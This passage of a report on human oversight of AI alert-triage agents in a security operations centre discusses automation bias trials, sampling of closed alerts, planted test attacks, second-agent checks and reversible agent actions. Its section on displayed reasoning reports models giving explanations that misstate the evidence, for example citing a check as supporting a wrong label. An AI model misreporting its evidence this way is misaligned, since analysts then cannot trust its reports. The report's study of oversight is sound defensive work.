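| 1 | Sign-ins by this account | Previous 30 days | 41 records |
| 2 | Programs started on the backup server | 02:00–03:00 UTC | 0 records |
| 3 | Changes to accounts and permissions | 02:00–03:00 UTC | 0 records |
| 4 | Maintenance calendar | That night | Failed: access denied |

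Line 2 shows that the agent searched using the alert's local time without converting it to UTC, which the SIEM uses to store times. Its search began 46 minutes after the sign-in, so it missed everything the account did in between. The agent repeated the error in line 3, and line 4 shows that it never saw a maintenance calendar.

An analyst might spot this in 20 seconds by comparing the search window with the time of the alert. Correcting the window and rerunning both searches might take another two minutes. This time the results show that the account created a second administrator at 01:19 UTC and switched off the backups at 01:26, as a ransomware gang might do before encrypting files.

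Every sentence in the summary is plausible, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. A reviewer who applies the rule that Tsegai and colleagues set for AIDA's Judge will look for a positive reason to believe the sign-in was harmless, and will find only a failed search.

A simple program could catch this error by flagging any search for related activity whose window leaves out the time of the alert. It wouldn't catch a search of the wrong server, so the analyst still has to read the log.

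### Evidence first or verdict first

A review that puts the evidence first might go in this order:

1. Read the original alert and note the time, account and machine.
2. Check the search log against them, and look for failed and missing searches.
3. Open the records behind the strongest evidence on each side, and rerun any empty search that the case depends on.
4. Write down a provisional verdict and a one-line reason.
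5. Read the agent's summary and verdict. If they differ from the provisional verdict, find the record that explains the difference.
6. Decide.

The practitioners Okada and colleagues interviewed wanted the opposite order, with a clear conclusion at the top so that readers can quickly decide what to do. That order suits managers and customers, who read a report to act on it. It also suits an analyst who has to approve isolating a server within minutes because an intruder may be moving between servers. A verdict can also direct her to the right part of a long file.

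An analyst who sees the agent's verdict first may interpret the evidence to fit it. After reading "harmless, 0.92", for example, she may take two searches that returned no records as confirmation and never check the time window they covered. Showing the evidence first is therefore the better default when the agent proposes "harmless", since these cases are rarely urgent. For urgent cases, the file can open with the severity and the requested action, and the analyst can check the two or three records that would justify that action.

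No order hides the agent's opinion completely. An analyst whose phone rings at 3 a.m. already knows that the agent considers the case serious.

### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for flaws in software, divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem the tool did not flag.

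The best evidence from security work is a trial of Microsoft's agent for phishing emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could read its explanations. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. A third group of 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know an agent was involved.

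The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Every queue contained one malicious email that the agent supposedly called harmless and one harmless email that it supposedly called malicious, each with a plausible but false explanation. The following table shows how often the analysts reached the wrong answer:

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Wrong with the verdict shown | Wrong without the agent |
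|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious (planted error) | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Not malicious (planted error) | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly labelled the planted attack email "not malicious", 46% of analysts missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the false verdict may not explain all of it. Analysts with the agent saw the suspected attacks first and then the planted email among 19 harmless ones, while the control group saw all the emails in random order. A long run of harmless emails could make anyone less alert. The third group had the same order as the agent group without the verdicts, so its results would separate the two effects, but Bono breaks down these errors only for the other two groups.

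Some of this deference was also reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which was true of their queues. An analyst who accepted all 20 such verdicts would have been right 19 times, but would have missed the one error that a reviewer is there to catch.

For "malicious" verdicts, Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent. They spent longer on malicious emails than the control group did, about 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) The accuracy figures are less conclusive because each analyst saw only one harmless email deliberately labelled malicious. The result is compatible with the verdict having any effect from 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers to 24 points more. The control group also called nearly half of these harmless emails malicious,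 so many of them must have looked suspicious even without the agent's verdict.

Smaller studies suggest that the wording of a model's answer affects whether people accept it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 58 non-experts a language model to help them recognise phishing emails or network intrusions. Participants did better with the model, but they accepted confidently worded answers more readily, whether or not the answers were right. Each person classified only two or three examples with the model, and the models used, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are old.

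Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that sometimes misled them. People who saw a run of correct recommendations early on tended to start accepting them almost automatically. Those who met an early error often kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. However, they also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants met an early error. Not all participants were professional analysts.

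Two other experiments suggest the task is difficult. In one, described in Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), people with a language model did better at routine work such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed wrong suggestions on harder tasks. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) secretly altered a chatbot to give 15 people some wrong security advice. The participants' trust in it was related to how familiar they were with the task and how confident they were in their own judgement.

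The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that as they delegate more to language models, they worry less about false positives and more about missing attacks because they rely too much on the models.

### Evidence from outside security

Experiments in other fields are larger but harder to apply to a SOC. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. A SOC should expect analysts to correct an agent's mistakes less often if overruling it means filling in a form while agreeing takes one click.

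Professionals doing their own work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without the bias all used experts on suitable tasks, and the evidence was much weaker in those of the nine that did the same. But the analysts in the phishing trial were also professionals doing a familiar task, with bonuses for accuracy and speed, and nearly half of them missed the planted attack.

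Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced it. A SOC therefore can't assume that giving analysts more time per case will by itself stop them from relying too much on the agent.

### Remedies and their costs

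The most direct remedy is to give the analyst the evidence without a recommendation. The control group in the phishing trial gives a rough idea of the drawbacks, although it also lacked the agent's ordering and explanations. Those analysts missed far fewer of the planted attacks than the group that saw the agent's verdicts, but they wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, compared with 14% in the other group. These extra false alarms show the harm from under-reliance, which means ignoring a tool when it is right. The control group also took longer to review its 25 emails (57 minutes against 51), though that difference could be due to chance.

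Whether hiding the agent's verdict is worthwhile depends on how many of the cases are attacks. Suppose that 1% of the cases the agent proposes to close are real attacks, that a needless investigation takes an hour and costs $100, and that the error rates from the phishing trial apply. Hiding the verdict would then lead to about 72 extra needless investigations, costing $7,200, for each extra attack caught. That is worthwhile if a missed attack costs $50,000. If only 0.1% of the cases are attacks, each extra attack caught costs about $72,000, and the SOC would do better to show the verdict. These error rates come from emails that took about two minutes each, so a SOC should measure its own before relying on this calculation.

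A second remedy is to have the analyst commit to her own judgement before she sees the agent's verdict, as in step 4 of the review order. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. It also preserves more of the agent's benefit, because she can still change her mind when the agent has found something she missed. But she may be reluctant to abandon an answer she has written down, which would be another form of under-reliance.

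Writing a provisional verdict also takes time. If it adds two minutes to each of the invented SOC's 130 daily cases, it takes 4.3 hours a day, most of one analyst's daily capacity. Requiring it only when the agent considers a case about an administrator or server harmless would take much less time and focus the effort where a mistake does the most damage. Checking already takes a lot of time. According to SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, 63% of security professionals in a survey said they spend more time reviewing and validating AI outputs, and 65% said they spend more time deciding when to trust them.

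Explanations are a less dependable remedy for over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that they can increase it, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An analyst can check "Account created at 01:19" in seconds if it links to the record, whereas a paragraph of argument may only make the verdict more persuasive.

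Analysts may also ignore explanations. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a case in which analysts made little use of a deployed tool for explaining AI results, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

In the phishing trial, everyone who saw a verdict was also told how often the agent is right, but over-reliance still occurred. A better-designed interface might help more, but *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there are few empirical studies of how trust signals affect analysts' decisions. Until there are more, a SOC can compare displays itself by planting a few false verdicts in its test cases.

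### The experiment with 148 participants

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested whether Dropzone AI's commercial agent helps people investigate escalated alerts (*Beyond the Hype*, 2025). Dropzone AI says in *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* that it commissioned the study. In its press release, the alliance (2025) describes Dropzone as a member that supported the project without influencing the content.

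In July and August 2025 the alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC and incident-response work to two groups. One used Dropzone's agent and the other worked by hand with tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Everyone investigated two alerts, the first about access to cloud storage and the second about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

| | Storage alert, with agent | Storage alert, by hand | Login alert, with agent | Login alert, by hand |
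|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 58 min | 105 min | 30 min | 78 min |
| Correct conclusion | 97% | 68% | 85% | 63% |

A conclusion counted as correct if the participant rightly judged whether the case needed further action. The gains in accuracy are 29 and 22 percentage points, though the press release lists them in the opposite order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports accuracy of 86% and 81% for the manual group, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. Those figures are probably mistakes, because they conflict with the alliance's own headline result.

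The alliance also scored each investigation for completeness against seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, the score fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the group with the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) attributes the decline to fatigue and says that the agent halved it. That is possible, but the second alert was also a different problem, and the manual group spent 26% less time on it and the group with the agent 48% less. The steps for the login alert may also have been easier to overlook.

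These results are good evidence that an agent can speed up an investigation. They don't show whether people would notice a wrong verdict, because none of the public accounts by the alliance, Dropzone or Virtualization Review mentions the agent giving one. It presumably got the storage alert right, since 97% of the people who used it did. If it was right both times, a participant could have got a perfect score by copying its answers. To measure over-reliance, the alliance would have needed at least one case in which the agent was wrong.

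Virtualization Review takes the participants' confidence as a sign that they did not over-rely on the agent, since both groups rated their confidence at about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 4. But the people working by hand were equally confident and got about a third of their conclusions wrong. Confidence had little to do with accuracy, so it can't show how carefully anyone checked.

### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

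Microsoft's earlier trials of Security Copilot, an AI assistant built into its security products, raise the same problem. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) asked outside participants to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write an incident report and choose a response, and gave half of them the assistant. *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* reports a version of the trial with 147 experienced security professionals.

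| Participants | Change in accuracy with Copilot | Change in speed or time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts new to the career | 44% more accurate | 26% faster |
| Experienced analysts | 7% more accurate | 22% faster |
| IT administrators | 35% more accurate | 30% less time |

The figures for new analysts come from Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*, and those for experienced analysts come from Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) tested the administrators on sign-in problems and device management rather than SOC triage.

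Novices gained much more accuracy than experienced analysts, as one would expect if the assistant supplied knowledge they lacked. But novices are also the least able to recognise a wrong answer. An average over all the tasks can't show how they handled wrong answers, because it combines the cases where Copilot was right with any where it was wrong. A large overall gain could hide a serious loss on the few cases where Copilot misled people, as happened in the phishing trial when Bono planted errors.

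Bono calculated that trial's headline figure, a 77% rise in the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), for emails on which the agent was always right. Microsoft (2026) advertised this as "77% more accurate verdicts" and called the studies independent, although Bono works for the company. When the agent's precision and recall were 80%, the F1 score rose by 48%, and the share of malicious emails caught did not change by a statistically significant amount. Both calculations also assume that the agent closes everything it considers harmless, so neither result applies when an analyst checks all its verdicts.

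### Whether displayed reasoning explains the verdict

Some products show the analyst the reasoning that a model wrote before its verdict. This reasoning may not be an accurate record of how the model decided, because it may leave out something that influenced the verdict or include a step that made no difference. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. One way to test this is to change part of the evidence and see whether the verdict and the explanation change to match.

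*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) reports an experiment in which models classified network traffic from the outputs of several tools, some of which the researchers had corrupted. When the models followed the corrupted outputs, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. These explanations appear to have been faithful, because the verdicts did depend on that number, but the verdicts were still wrong, because an attacker who can corrupt the tools can also control how many agree.

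In another arrangement, the models also received a score from a check that compared the traffic with known examples. In 307 cases they adopted the corrupted label although the check pointed to the right one, and 88% of their explanations cited the check as support for the wrong label. In one explanation, for example, the check was said to favour "benign" when it favoured a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic. A fixed rule applied to the same score never followed the corrupted label. An analyst who read only the explanation would have believed that an extra check confirmed the verdict, but she could have found the error by looking at the score.

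These were explanations of verdicts, not necessarily a reasoning model's full working. The error rate also depended heavily on the model. In a simpler version of the system, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 94 of the 100 errors. Stronger models may misreport their evidence much less often, but an analyst can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation does so.

In the phishing trial, Bono took the false explanations from other emails or wrote generic ones, so they had played no part in any verdict on the email the analyst was reviewing. He chose them to avoid obvious conflicts with that email, and nearly half of the analysts accepted the planted "not malicious" verdict.

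Retrieved records are safer to check because the model did not write them. If the agent misreads a sign-in record, the record stays the same, and a second person can run the search again and compare the result with the agent's claim. However, an intruder with administrator rights may have deleted some records, though copies of the logs on a separate system help with this. The agent also chose which records to fetch, so a file of genuine records can still be one-sided. The list of what the agent did not examine helps with that problem.

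Displayed reasoning is still a useful source of leads. If the model considered a stolen password and then dropped the idea, the analyst can look for the record that ruled it out. If there isn't one, she can run the search herself.

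## Checking the alerts the agent has closed

Analysts at the invented SOC read all of the roughly 130 cases the agent escalates each day, so they have a fair chance of noticing a wrong verdict. The agent's closures are harder to supervise because nobody reads the other 9,870 or so alerts, and nothing flags a missed attack among them.

With a recall of about 97%, which AIDA achieved in testing, the agent misses roughly one attack every three days. The share of closures that are correct barely changes when an agent misses more attacks, so the SOC has to look specifically for missed attacks.

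### What a random sample can find

The obvious check is to have analysts re-examine some closures picked at random. Suppose they review 300 a day and recognise every miss they come across. The number of misses they can expect to find is

300 / 9,870 × 0.3 ≈ 0.009 a day,

or one about every 110 days. Over the same period, the agent would miss about 33 attacks. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 75 hours a day, which is the work of 12 or 13 analysts and more than twice what the escalated cases need. At $25 per review, each miss would cost about $825,000 to find. A SOC that could afford only 20 reviews a day would wait four and a half years for its first.

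The same sample is much better at exposing a bad agent:

| | Agent with 97% recall | Agent with 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed per day | 0.3 | 4 |
| Average wait before 300 reviews a day find a miss | 110 days | 8 days |
| Misses found in 30 days, on average | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Chance of finding none in 30 days | 76% | 3% |

If analysts find three or four misses in a month, the agent is almost certainly much worse than its test scores suggested. A month with no misses is reassuring, but a single day with none means very little. If q is the share of closed alerts that were real attacks, the chance that n randomly chosen closed alerts include no attack is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So after n reviews with no misses, analysts can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

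For 300 reviews, 3/n is 1%, and 1% of 9,870 closures is nearly 100 missed alerts a day. That is ten times the number of attack-related alerts the SOC receives in a day, so a clean sample of 300 doesn't show that the agent catches any attacks. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would pass the same check about three days in four.

Samples with no missed attacks can be combined across days, provided that nobody changes the agent in between. The invented SOC's pass mark allows the agent to miss 5% of attacks, or one every two days. Confirming from random samples that the agent meets this mark would take about 59,000 reviews with no missed attacks, or nearly 200 days at 300 reviews a day. An agent with 97% recall exceeds the pass mark but would probably fail this test, because 59,000 of its closures would contain about 1.8 missed attacks on average.

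### Looking where misses are likely

Analysts find more missed attacks per hour if they concentrate on risky closures, such as alerts the agent closed after its searches returned nothing. In the ALERT-BENCH study by Tsegai and colleagues, these alerts made up about a third of the missed attacks and were roughly twice as likely to be attacks as alerts closed after a search had found something.

Another kind involves machines and accounts where a miss would do serious harm. Analysts at the invented SOC already decide the cases about administrators and servers, but the agent may still close an alert about the laptop of the person who approves payments. Checking these closures won't necessarily uncover more misses, but any it finds will matter more. A third kind comes from detection rules that have recently changed, or whose alerts the agent has only just been allowed to close.

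Suppose that 900 of the day's 9,870 closures are risky in one of these ways and that they contain half of the misses. If analysts review 240 of the 900 and 60 of the rest, they will find a miss about every 24 days instead of every 110. Spending all 300 reviews on the risky closures would only reduce this to 20 days, and the SOC would learn nothing about the other 8,970, so the 60 ordinary reviews are worth keeping.

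To estimate the total number of misses from such a sample, the SOC has to multiply the misses found in each group by the ratio of closures to sampled closures in that group. Each miss found among the risky closures counts as about four (900/240), and each one among the ordinary closures counts as about 150 (8,970/60). A single miss among the ordinary closures can therefore change the estimate substantially, so the SOC should take a larger sample before drawing a conclusion.

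A weighted sample finds more misses than a random one only if the closures judged risky contain more than their share of them. A warning sign may also be too common to help. AIDA had at least one empty search when investigating four of the seven attacks it missed, but its investigations of harmless alerts averaged more than one each, so that sign alone would probably pick out a large share of the closures. A narrower sign is a search that returns only the alert under investigation. In the one attack that AIDA missed in its second scenario, it searched for a web address that appeared once in a long scan, got back only the original alert, and concluded that nothing else had happened.

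### Planting attacks

The SOC staged attacks to test the agent before it went live, and can keep doing so afterwards. A script might sign in to a test account from an unfamiliar address and set up mail forwarding, and the team then checks whether the agent escalated the alert. As in the shadow period, the analysts on shift shouldn't know about the tests in advance. Somebody outside the shift should hold a list of the staged attacks, so that the SOC doesn't call a customer about one or dismiss a real attack as a test.

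The SOC knows the truth about every planted attack, so it learns more about the agent's recall from 50 of them than from months of random reviews. If the agent catches 48 of the 50, the best estimate of its recall is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 99.5%. At the invented SOC, that is between 1.4 missed attacks a day and one every 20 days. The interval is too wide to show that the agent meets the 5% limit on misses, but it rules out a recall of 60%, at which the agent would catch about 30. If the agent keeps up the same rate for four months and catches 192 of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 92% to 98%.

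The interval allows for chance but not for a poor choice of attacks. Fifty small variations on one script amount to little more than one test, and people can plant only the attacks they have thought of. Details that mark an attack as planted, such as a machine name that begins with "test" or a user who has never sent an email, may also lead the agent to a verdict that it wouldn't reach on a real employee's laptop.

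Airports have the same difficulty. Many use a system that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags, and many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that the combined images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

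Planted attacks also can't uncover an intruder who is already inside. They only measure how often the agent misses similar attacks, so the SOC still needs other methods to find real attacks among the alerts the agent has closed.

### Reviewers who almost never see a miss

The sampling arithmetic optimistically assumed that reviewers recognise every missed attack. At the invented SOC, about one closure in 33,000 is a missed attack, so an analyst who reviewed 24 random closures every working day would see one roughly every six years. Targets are far more common even in cancer screening, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

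People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for an object in an image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, though rarity alone can hardly explain the second figure.

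People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. They become less willing to report a target, so they make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. They also decide sooner that there is no target and look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The equivalent in a SOC would be an analyst who agrees with the closure sooner and opens fewer records. Loss of attention may be the main cause of missed targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the minds of 60 people wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

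In the experiment closest to a SOC's work, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, meaning that each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call the implication a "prevalence paradox": as automation removes more attacks, people become worse at catching the ones that remain. They also consider whether an attacker could cause this deliberately.

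Auditing closures differs from clerical work, and an analyst with a checklist and time to run her own searches may do better. But the lowest rate in the experiment was more than 300 times the rate of misses among the invented SOC's closures. If reviewers there recognise only half of the misses they see, the wait to find one doubles to 220 days. If they then found no misses in a sample of 300, they could conclude only that the share of missed attacks was below about 2%, which a perfect reviewer could conclude from a sample of 150.

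The SOC can measure how often reviewers recognise an attack by planting case files from staged attacks among the closures they review. It presents these files as ordinary closures and counts how many the reviewers reopen. Fifteen planted cases in a day's 300 would make attacks 5% of the queue and give the SOC about 450 results a month, enough for a good estimate.

It is less certain that planted cases make reviewers more attentive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. In one set of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants were told whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which is a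 serious drawback in radiology, but a SOC may accept an occasional needless hour of investigation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image. Double reading is the natural alternative, but it takes twice the staff time.

The type of planted case matters too. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of whichever type of target was rarer, even when the overall rate of targets stayed the same. Planting many obvious phishing emails may therefore not help an analyst notice a stolen cloud key. The planted cases should resemble the attacks the agent is most likely to miss.

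An easier measure is to mix the sampled closures into the queue of escalated cases and hide the agent's verdicts from the analysts. About 10 of the 130 escalated cases are attacks, so if the SOC adds 20 closures, attacks still make up more than 6% of the cases the analysts read. Hiding the verdicts also guards against automation bias.

### A second investigation

Software can re-examine every closed alert for much less than it costs to have people review a sample. A second agent investigates each alert without seeing the first agent's verdict, and an analyst reads the case if the two disagree. The value of this check depends on whether the second agent catches the attacks that the first one misses, which its overall recall doesn't measure.

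ALERT-BENCH allows a rough test of second checks because several methods investigated the same alerts. AIDA caught 86 of the 91 attacks that Direct-Prompt had closed, so it would have been an excellent second check. Direct-Prompt would have been much less useful as a check on AIDA, because it caught only 2 of the 7 attacks that AIDA missed, despite catching 60% of attacks overall. The five original methods also tended to miss the same attacks. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed about 9 attacks, but they missed 26.

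Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence either. The GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B versions of AIDA had identical totals on the 300-alert subset and disagreed on only two alerts. Each missed four attacks, so at least three of those must have been the same. The two versions shared their instructions and search tools, which may explain the overlap.

Even a weak second check may be worth paying for. Direct-Prompt costs about 1.6 cents per alert, or $160 a day for all 9,870 closures. At its error rate in the test, it would also send analysts about ten harmless cases a day, which would cost $250 to review. If it caught two of every seven attacks the first agent missed, it would find one about every 12 days, at about $5,000 each. This estimate rests on only seven missed attacks, and the true cost could be several times higher, but random sampling costs $825,000 for each missed attack it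 finds.

A second investigation is more likely to catch a miss if it starts from different evidence. When AIDA missed the scan, all three of its roles had accepted the same incomplete search. A second agent would have been more likely to find the scan if it had started from everything the web server received that hour instead of from the alert. The log lines in three of AIDA's other misses differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number, so a person or an agent would have had to look at the surrounding activity to recognise them.

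Agreement between two investigations is a reason to move a closure down the list for human review, but not to exclude it altogether.

### Working back from a confirmed attack

After every confirmed attack, the SOC can check whether the agent wrongly closed any related alerts. Once investigators know which machines, accounts, addresses and files the attacker used, they can retrieve every alert involving them that the agent closed. An analyst then judges whether the agent should have escalated each alert, given the evidence available at the time. If so, the case belongs in the set of attacks that the SOC replays whenever it retests the agent.

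Reviewing the agent's verdicts on alerts from known attacks takes few hours and, unlike a planted test, involves real attackers. But it covers only the attacks that were discovered. It can also make the agent look better than it is, because many attacks are discovered when the agent escalates one of their alerts. The SOC should separately count attacks it learned about some other way, such as from a customer, the police or a ransom note. If the agent had closed alerts from most of those, its recall is probably worse than the overall record suggests.

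The SOC can do the same when another organisation reports an attack, by searching the alerts its agent has closed for the files and addresses in the report. This only works if the SOC still has the records. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) dates the start of one campaign to November 2022, four months before security companies exposed it. By then, a SOC that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted those from the start of the campaign.

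### The 3CX alerts

3CX sells software for making phone calls over the internet and had more than 600,000 customers at the time of the attack. According to MITRE, an employee ran a trading program that contained malware, which let attackers reach the systems where 3CX built its desktop app. Customers then received an infected version of the app with a valid 3CX signature.

On 22 March 2023, the security company SentinelOne began to see a spike in alerts about the 3CX desktop app's behaviour, and its endpoint tool quarantined the installers. That day a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other antivirus products were flagging the app, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023). TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that the forum's moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to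 contact that company. Fortinet, another security company, says many organisations treated the alerts as false positives and set exceptions, which tell a security tool to ignore a program.

3CX made the same mistake. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security tools often flagged apps of this kind, so the company didn't take the alert very seriously. It uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus engines. None flagged it, "so we just left it at that", Galea said. The company checked again a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). On 29 March CrowdStrike reported the attack publicly, and 3CX confirmed it the next day.

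The people who dismissed these alerts reasoned much as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did, although no AI agent was involved. SentinelOne's tool had flagged the app's behaviour, and a clean antivirus scan didn't explain that behaviour. Because antivirus engines are weakest against malware they haven't seen before, the clean scan was little better than a search that returned no results, and repeating it added almost nothing. Looking for later signs of an attack might not have helped either, because some of the malware stayed inactive for one to four weeks before continuing, according to MITRE.

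3CX had a legitimate reason to doubt the alert, because its app had a long history of false alarms. But several customers were reporting the same alert about a recent update, and that should have counted for more than the app's history.

The exceptions were more dangerous than ordinary closures. An exception can prevent later alerts from appearing, so no sample of closed alerts would include them. A SOC should have an analyst approve each exception, limit it to one version of a program, and give it an expiry date.

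After 29 March, once 3CX had published the affected version numbers, a customer's SOC could search its closed alerts for them, remove the exceptions, and check what each machine had done since the update. The attackers had installed further malware at only some organisations, mainly in defence and cryptocurrency, but a customer could not know whether it was one of them until it reopened the alerts.

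## Approving, limiting and undoing an agent's actions

When an agent wrongly closes an alert, any harm that follows comes from the attacker. An agent that can isolate machines or disable accounts can cause harm itself, even when there is no attack. The harm from a mistaken action depends partly on how long the SOC takes to reverse it.

### Five actions and how to reverse them

The times in this table are rough estimates for the invented SOC, counted from the moment somebody notices the mistake.

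| Action | Harm if the verdict is wrong | How to reverse it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Its users can't work, and neither can anyone who depends on it | Release it from the console, or at the machine itself if that fails | Minutes, or hours if someone has to go there |
| Disable an account | Its owner can't sign in, or software that uses it stops | Re-enable it and rerun any jobs that failed | Minutes for the account, up to a day for the jobs |
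| Delete an email | The recipient misses an order or a deadline | Restore it from quarantine or a backup | Minutes while a copy exists, otherwise impossible |
| Block an internet address | Staff or customers lose every service at that address | Remove the block from each device that enforces it | Minutes to an hour |
| Edit a detection rule | The SIEM stops raising alerts about some attacks | Restore the old rule and run it over the logs from the gap | Minutes for the rule, days for the missed alerts |

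Isolation can be hard to reverse. Microsoft's Defender manual page *Take response actions on a device* describes a button that releases a machine at any time. But it warns that machines that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from full isolation, because they can lose contact with the service that would release them. According to *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from the managed provider Red Canary, someone then has to copy a script to the machine and run it there as an administrator. Each script works on only one machine and expires after three days. If each machine took 15 minutes, freeing 400 laptops this way would take 100 hours.

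A mistaken isolation order can also take effect days after it is sent. If a laptop is switched off at the time, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so an order sent on Friday evening could disconnect the laptop on Monday morning. Windows notifies the user of the isolation, but macOS and Linux do not, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Users of those machines may therefore assume the Wi-Fi is faulty and take longer to call the help desk.

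A wrong edit to a detection rule is the hardest of these mistakes to notice, because analysts don't see the alerts it suppresses. Rule edits are rarely urgent, so the agent can draft the change and an analyst can test it on old attacks before approving it.

A milder action is sometimes enough. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks recommends reducing a user's privileges or asking for further proof of identity while analysts investigate. His company sells tools for this, but the reasoning is sound, since a needless isolation can waste a morning, far more than the minute it takes to sign in again. Microsoft Defender takes a similar approach to compromised domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's sign-ins. It blocks only certain kinds of traffic to and from them, so that the rest of the organisation can keep working.

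### Four ways to involve a person

The authority table set out who decides on each action at the invented SOC. The SOC also has to choose what happens when that person doesn't respond.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Nothing happens, and any attacker carries on | Servers, administrators' accounts, detection rules |
| Action after a period for veto | The action goes ahead late | Blocking an address that staff may need |
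| Automatic action that expires unless confirmed | The action takes effect at once and later lapses | Laptops and ordinary accounts at night |
| Full automation within fixed limits | The action stands until someone reverses it | Ending a suspicious session, quarantining known malware |

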